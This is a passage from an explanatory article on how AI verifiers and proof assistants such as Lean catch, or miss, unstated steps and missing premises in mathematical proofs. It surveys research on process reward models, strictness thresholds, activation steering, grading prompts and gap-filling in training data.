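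On the remaining questions, accuracy was 8.8 percentage points higher with the separate verifier than with the best alternative. When the models checked their own steps instead, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. Because Kwon and colleagues removed every question that didn't fit the format, the gain may be smaller on ordinary questions.

### Proof assistants and the de Bruijn factor

Lean, the proof assistant mentioned earlier, requires writers to be much more explicit. It accepts a proof only if every inference follows by its rules from definitions, axioms and facts already proved. A writer can write "sorry" in place of a missing part, but Lean warns that the proof is incomplete. To get from x² = 3x to x = 3, the writer would have to cancel x, and the rule for cancelling a factor in Lean's library requires a proof that the factor isn't zero. The problem doesn't provide one, so the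 writer can't finish the proof.

Writers don't have to spell out every small step in Lean, because it has tactics, which are programs that search for a proof. One of them, linarith, handles linear equations and inequalities. It can prove x = 5 from 3(x + 2) = 21 without being given the step x + 2 = 7. The tactic has to produce a complete derivation, which Lean then checks, so it can't fill a gap by assuming something convenient. This is the main difference from a language model that fills gaps in prose.

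Comparing formal proofs with their informal originals gives a rough idea of how much mathematicians normally leave out. Wiedijk, in *The "de Bruijn factor"*, defines this factor as the size of a formalisation divided by the size of the informal text. He named it after N. G. de Bruijn, who ran an early project on machine-checked mathematics and estimated the factor at "something like 10 or 20". People usually compress both files before comparing them, so that long symbol names and blank space don't distort the result.

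Later measurements are mostly lower. *Formalising Szemerédi's Regularity Lemma and Roth's Theorem on Arithmetic Progressions in Isabelle/HOL* (2022) gives a factor of about four for two well-known theorems. Each takes about six pages in the original, and the Isabelle versions take roughly 1,000 and 1,500 lines. For one Lean proof, a user in the Zulip Chat Archive (2020) reported 1,159 compressed bytes of ordinary text and 5,931 of Lean, a factor of about five. But the factor depends heavily on how the original author writes. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) reports a factor of 20 or more, counted in lines, for a proof that only sketches its key points.

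The factor of four is only a rough measure of how much of the proof was missing, because some of the extra length is notation, and some of what the author omitted isn't counted because a tactic or the library supplies it. *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (2016) gives some idea of the effect of tactics. It estimates a factor of 7.7 for the prime number theorem in Metamath, which stores every step in full, compared with 4.8 for an earlier version in Isabelle.

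The library can matter even more. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports a factor slightly below 1, so the formal version was shorter than the paper it formalises, partly because the necessary background was already in the library. Even so, 53 of the formal version's 240 lines prove things that the paper doesn't show explicitly. That 22% perhaps measures what the paper's author left out more directly than the factor does.

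When a proof cites a result that Lean's library lacks, formalizing that short citation can take many lines. In *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), more than 1,000 of about 3,500 lines of Lean prove one classical theorem that the argument uses. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to translate the literature on finite simple groups into Lean, one-page sections needed from 5,034 to 103,572 lines, including the library code they depend on. So the length of a passage is a poor guide to how much a reader has to supply.

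### What a formal proof leaves unchecked

Lean can check a proof of a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement matches what the author wrote in ordinary language. If a translator adds "x is not 0" as a hypothesis, Lean will accept a proof that x² = 3x implies x = 3. The proof has no gap, but it doesn't answer the original question, "Which real numbers x satisfy x² = 3x?", because it excludes x = 0. The missing premise is now a hypothesis in the formal statement, and only someone who compares that statement with the original text will notice that it was added.

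Language models sometimes change the meaning of what they translate. In Guo and colleagues' test on students' proofs, this happened far more often with incorrect steps than with correct ones, so translations are least reliable for the errors a verifier needs to catch.

*AIProver* (2026), a system in which language models translate research mathematics into Lean, includes a checklist against such changes. It forbids "sorry", new axioms and hypotheses that the original doesn't have. The checker must either declare the formal and informal versions equivalent or list every mismatch. Tactics may finish steps that are also routine in the original, but the translator may not replace the whole argument with a library result that already states the theorem. That replacement would be logically valid, but it would show nothing about the original argument, just as a premise that contains the conclusion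 would show nothing about it.

Some authors divide the work between software and people. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI systems found the proofs and wrote the Lean code, while the human author checked the main definitions and statements. *Distinguishing sets and measures from their planar Brownian images* (2026) uses a program to confirm that its nine main results, as stated in one Lean file, are the ones proved in another. The program compares only Lean code, so readers have to consult separate files to see how the code corresponds to the article.

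Even a perfect match between the statements doesn't show that the written proof is complete, because the formal proof may take another route. *Almost all primes are partially regular* reports that an AI tool called AxiomProver, given only the statement of the paper's main theorem, found a proof that Lean accepted. At first glance, that proof didn't resemble the paper's argument. The theorem is then true as formalised, but a reader who wants to know whether a particular line of the paper follows from the one before still has to check that line. AIProver's checklist is also meant to address this problem, by requiring every intermediate result of the original to appear in the Lean version and the main proof to use it in the same place.

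## Can training or instructions make verifiers notice gaps?

Writing premises down and formalising proofs both change the text that a verifier reads. It would often take less work to change the verifier instead, by retraining it, adjusting it internally or giving it better instructions. Any of these can make a verifier reject more reasoning, but it may be rejecting more of everything, so how often it rejects sound reasoning matters as much as how often it catches faulty reasoning.

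### What a stricter threshold costs

Suppose a PRM checks 900 sound solutions and 100 with a harmful gap. The user rejects a solution if any step scores below a threshold. The numbers below are invented, but raising the threshold can only increase both catches and false alarms. The last column is calculated much like Zheng and colleagues' F1.

| Threshold | Gaps caught (of 100) | Gaps missed | False alarms (of 900) | Rejections that are right | F1 |
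|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 70 | 18 | 63% | 46 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 72 | 41% | 65 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 225 | 24% | 72 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 540 | 14% | 55 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 catches 20 more gaps and adds 54 false alarms, about 3 per gap. The next 20 gaps come with about 8 false alarms each, and the 20 after that with about 16 each. A referee might be willing to reread eight sound proofs to find one more bad one. In reinforcement learning, a threshold of 0.7 would penalise a quarter of the sound solutions, which seems much harder to accept.

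F1 is highest at 0.7, although three in four rejections there are wrong. F1 gives faulty and sound solutions equal weight, but sound ones are nine times as common in this example. If half the solutions had gaps, going from 0.5 to 0.7 would catch 100 more gaps with only 85 more false alarms. So a strict verifier can do well on a benchmark even if most of its rejections are wrong in use.

Long solutions make this worse, because one flagged step is enough to reject the whole solution. A PRM that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps would reject 49% of sound 13-step solutions, if its mistakes were independent.

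### Labels from planning problems

The cheaper ways of labelling steps can reward an omission that doesn't affect the answer. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) instead get exact labels from planning problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language in which every action has preconditions.

One of their domains has a ferry that carries one car at a time. Loading a car at the south bank requires the car and the ferry to be there and the ferry to be empty. The current state lists every fact that holds, so a program only has to look these conditions up. If the ferry is at the north bank, the car can't be loaded and the step scores 0. Any fact not on the list is false, so the program never has to determine whether a missing condition is common knowledge or derivable.

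Possible actions get higher scores:

- 0.25 if they make the goal unreachable
- 0.5 if the best plan must then return to an earlier state
- 0.75 if they are valid but not part of a best plan
- 1 if they are part of a best plan.

At each state, the program scores several random actions, including impossible ones, then takes the best action and repeats. Templates turn the actions into English sentences. This produced about 985,000 labelled steps from 14,714 problems.

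Pisano and Navigli trained PRMs on Math-Shepherd's labels, with and without an equal number of planning examples. They also further trained an existing PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on planning examples. The table shows the PRMBench results, and its last two columns cover the whole benchmark.

| Training | Missing prerequisites (PRM-Score) | Overall PRM-Score | Correct steps accepted | Erroneous steps caught |
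|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 51.7 | 54.0 | 77.3% | 33.9% |
| Math-Shepherd and planning | 56.8 | 61.0 | 85.6% | 37.9% |
| Planning only | 59.2 | 61.4 | 81.4% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 57.6 | 65.5 | 95.4% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and planning | 60.2 | 67.5 | 92.8% | 39.2% |

Adding planning examples to Math-Shepherd increased the share of errors caught and reduced false alarms; a stricter threshold alone can't do both. But the combined training set was twice as large, and there was no comparison with an equal amount of extra mathematical data. The Qwen PRM caught 8.6 percentage points more of the erroneous steps and wrongly flagged 2.6 percentage points more of the correct ones.

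Labels based on preconditions probably have no special benefit for detecting missing prerequisites. The Math-Shepherd model gained 5.1 points in that category but gained more in six of the other seven error categories. The Qwen PRM gained 2.6 points, its second-largest gain, after circular logic. A different training method, described in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), uses 12,000 paired examples and raised the same PRM's prerequisite score by about as much, from 57.7 to 60.4. Either method brings this small PRM level with the 72B version, but still far below the human score.

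Despite these gains, the Qwen PRM's average for PRMBench's "sensitivity" group fell from 75.5 to 60.2 after the planning training. The whole drop comes from the multi-solution category, where the score fell from 99.7 to 49.9. That category has no erroneous steps, so Pisano and Navigli probably averaged in a zero as the score for such steps.

The model trained only on planning problems, with no labelled mathematical steps, scored 59.2 on missing prerequisites, so some of what it learned seems to transfer to mathematics. But on Zheng and colleagues' grade-school problems, it accepted only 9.3% of the sound solutions, which makes it almost useless by itself.

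The tradeoff was smaller for the Qwen PRM on whole solutions. On the two Olympiad-level sets, it found the first error in about 2 percentage points more of the faulty solutions but accepted about 4 points fewer of the sound ones. If there were nine sound solutions for every faulty one, that would mean 16 to 18 additional false alarms for each extra error found.

The labels also don't distinguish the two kinds of omission. If a plan says "load the car" while the ferry is at the other bank, a reader would assume that the ferry sails across first. The step gets a 0 anyway, just as it would if nothing could bring the ferry over. A PRM trained on such labels learns to penalize skipped steps, but not to judge which ones are harmless.

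Pisano and Navigli also looked at 100 examples and found the retrained PRMs better at catching invalid assumptions and unjustified constraints. For instance, one solution counted only arrangements that kept objects in fixed groups, although the problem allowed others. This is close to a missing premise, since nothing in the problem supports the restriction. However, the solution stated the restriction, so the PRM had a written step to mark as wrong.

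### Adjusting strictness from inside

Zhou and colleagues make a verifier stricter without retraining it by changing its hidden state, the list of numbers that a language model computes at each position in a text. They had found that the hidden state at the blank line before a verifier discusses a step shows whether it leans towards accepting or rejecting that step.

To measure that leaning, they took 500 faulty solutions and had the model check each one 16 times. They kept the solutions for which at least one check found the first error and at least one passed everything. They then averaged the hidden states just before the correct rejections and just before the wrong acceptances, and subtracted:

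d = (average before correct rejections) − (average before wrong acceptances).

When the model checks a new solution, they replace the hidden state h at each blank line with

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖,

where α sets the strength and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula turns h towards rejection and keeps its length the same. A second direction, made in the same way from 500 sound solutions, turns it towards acceptance.

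On the MATH set, the best setting of the strict direction reduced the number of wrongly passed solutions by 33.3%, and the lenient direction reduced the number of wrongly rejected solutions by 56.5%. But applying one direction to every solution has the same drawback as moving a threshold, because reducing one kind of mistake increases the other.

The full method, VerifySteer, therefore first uses a small classifier to predict from the hidden state whether the solution is sound. It applies the strict direction to solutions that look faulty, the lenient direction to those that look sound, and neither to those in between. It also skips any blank line where the hidden state already points in the chosen direction.

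The table compares a basic prompt, a critical prompt, and the critical prompt with VerifySteer. The critical prompt for Zheng and colleagues' problems tells the model to recalculate and be "as critical as possible". The critical prompt for *Hard2Verify* tells it to act as a strict grader. The first two rows show averages over Zheng and colleagues' four sets.

| Verifier | First error found: basic / critical / steered | Sound solutions passed: basic / critical / steered |
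|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.0% / 16.0% / 19.1% | 85.5% / 60.5% / 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.2% / 60.6% / 63.7% | 82.2% / 83.2% / 83.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode, on *Hard2Verify* | 12.8% / 18.0% / 21.5% | 94.0% / 78.6% / 76.2% |

On the first collection, the critical prompt helped Qwen3-8B find more errors without rejecting more sound solutions. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it raised the share of errors found by 4 percentage points and the share of sound solutions rejected by 25 points. On the grade-school set, the smaller model's false alarm rate rose from 3.6% to 23.3%, while the share of errors it found rose only from 17.9% to 22.2%. Its F1 still rose from 30.2 to 34.5, although with 900 sound and 100 faulty solutions, the change would mean about 4 more errors found and 177 more false alarms.

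Steering added about 3 points to the errors found in each row. Its largest gain was on FARE-20B, a model already trained as a verifier. The percentages are consistent with 158 faulty and 42 sound solutions in *Hard2Verify*, so FARE-20B found 59 errors instead of 45 and passed 34 sound solutions instead of 32. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Zhou and colleagues chose which layers to adjust partly from results on the grade-school test set.

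Steering wasn't tested separately on omissions. The strict steering direction comes from errors that the model found in at least one of 16 checks, so it might help a verifier that notices a gap but usually lets it pass. It seems less likely to help one that never notices the gap, because stricter checking doesn't supply the missing derivation.

### Telling the verifier to look for gaps

Telling a model to be critical doesn't tell it what to look for. Madiraju had a model label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 0.608 to 0.392, and the share of contradictory questions correctly labelled REJECT fell from 0.300 to 0.050. This is little evidence about verifiers, because the result comes from one prompt on Gemma-4-E2B, which was answering questions rather than judging solutions. Madiraju didn't test an instruction to check that every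 step is there.

Some verifier prompts don't mention gaps. Pandit and colleagues tell the model that a step is correct if its content is correct and consistent with the problem and the earlier steps. Their human experts, however, gave no credit to steps that rely on unjustified claims. A verifier that follows the prompt and passes a true but unproved claim would be marked wrong, so the instructions may explain some of the low catch rates on *Hard2Verify*.

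Petrov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a completeness prompt, which is the closest thing to an "is every step shown?" instruction. Under this prompt, a solution is complete only if it includes every step with clear logic, but it may skip steps that need little reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B, the cheaper checker that mostly erred by passing incomplete solutions, was also told to check completeness, so comparing the two models doesn't show how much the instructions helped.

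A more detailed prompt, in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), separates critical errors from justification gaps. When the verifier finds a gap, it must explain it, assume that the step's conclusion is true and go on checking. It can then still catch a false statement in line 8 after finding a gap in line 3. But this depends on the verifier classifying the fault correctly. If it mistakes the error in "x² = 3x, so x = 3" for a gap and assumes the conclusion, it may find nothing wrong with the later steps.

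*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) lists omissions that make an answer incomplete, such as a missing case or a missing proof that a value is the smallest possible. The verifier must not mark an answer incomplete for omitting routine algebra or "a proof bridge that could be filled without changing the answer". Taken literally, the second exemption covers any gap that can be repaired when the answer is right, however long the repair takes.

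It may work better to have the verifier check an explicit claim that the solution is complete. In an example from *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), a solution to x² = 4 over the real numbers gives only 2. Substituting 2 into the equation reveals no error, so the method has the verifier check the claim that {2} is the complete set of real solutions, which is false because −2 is also a solution. Checking the same claim about {3} would expose the missing solution 0 in x² = 3x. The paper proves that this process covers completeness if the claims include every completeness requirement and the verifier judges each claim reliably, but meeting those two conditions is most of the difficulty in practice.

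Instructions can also make a grader overlook a gap it would otherwise notice. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that a human gave 1 mark. GPT-5 Mini graded it 16 times with each of two templates. Without a rubric, its average mark was 2.94, and in a typical response it objected that a chain of inequalities was "asserted without clear derivation". With the full template, which included a rubric, it gave 7 marks every time and called the same step "clear and valid". This is one selected case, though, and in Ma and colleagues' tests a marking scheme made o3 more accurate on average.

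A language model grading work from a university course made the opposite mistake, marking students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares the model's grades with those of graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. The two groups of assistants agreed with each other on the quality of 86.7% of solutions, and the model agreed with them on 67.3% and 62.7%. The skipped steps explain only part of the disagreement, because the model also treated minor errors as major ones and penalised approaches that differed from the instructor's.

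False alarms matter less if the verifier only flags passages for a judge to check, as o4-mini did for the judges working with Dekoninck and colleagues. The judge spends some time reading the flagged passage, but rejects the proof only if they agree with the flag.

### Filling gaps in the solutions that models learn from

The remaining option is to get the author to leave fewer gaps. *Mind the Gap* first tested whether omissions in training data do harm. It removed lines from the solutions in MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 worked problems, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the shortened solutions for 200 training steps, and tested the model on grade-school problems.

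| Lines removed from each solution | Accuracy after 200 training steps |
|---|---|
| None | 67.6% |
| One | 62.8% |
| Two | 60.4% |
| Three | 39.8% |
| All but the last | 13.7% |

The paper reports that removing three lines causes a loss of up to 27.83%, which is the difference in percentage points at the last measurement. The difference was 41 points ten training steps earlier, so the exact figure means little. Still, omissions clearly cause a loss, at least when they are this large.

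They then used CoT-Bridge to fill gaps in two existing datasets and trained models on the results. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of math problems. For comparison, it includes data in which a prompted 72B model looked for the gaps and filled them.

| Model and training data | Original data | Filled by prompted 72B model | Filled by CoT-Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MetaMathQA | 33.1 | 31.1 | 34.4 |
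| Llama 3.1 8B, NuminaMath | 43.9 | 48.4 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | 42.6 | 44.8 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 52.9 | 54.4 | 56.3 |

The largest gain is 5.87 points, but nearly half of it comes from a competition set of only 40 problems. Without that set, the average gain would be 3.9 points. It also matters where steps are added. On NuminaMath, adding them at random places improved the Qwen model by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.4 for CoT-Bridge.

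These results measure how well models solve problems, not how well they verify solutions. A solver that learned from fuller solutions may also write fuller ones, which would leave the verifier fewer gaps to fill, but the experiments didn't test this.

In one experiment, the researchers used a verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, to score the steps that CoT-Bridge had added to NuminaMath, and removed those that scored below 0.1. Accuracy fell from 56.3% to 55.0%. They suggest that the PRM may have misjudged some useful steps. Another possibility is that removing even a poor step reopens a gap.

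Filling gaps could help or mislead a verifier, depending on what the model adds. For "x² = 3x, so x = 3", a model might insert "divide both sides by x". That makes the faulty operation explicit, so a verifier can check whether x could be zero. Or the model might insert "since x is not 0", the unsupported premise that VeriCoT's solver would also accept. Anyone who fills gaps before verification would therefore need to check each added step against the original problem.
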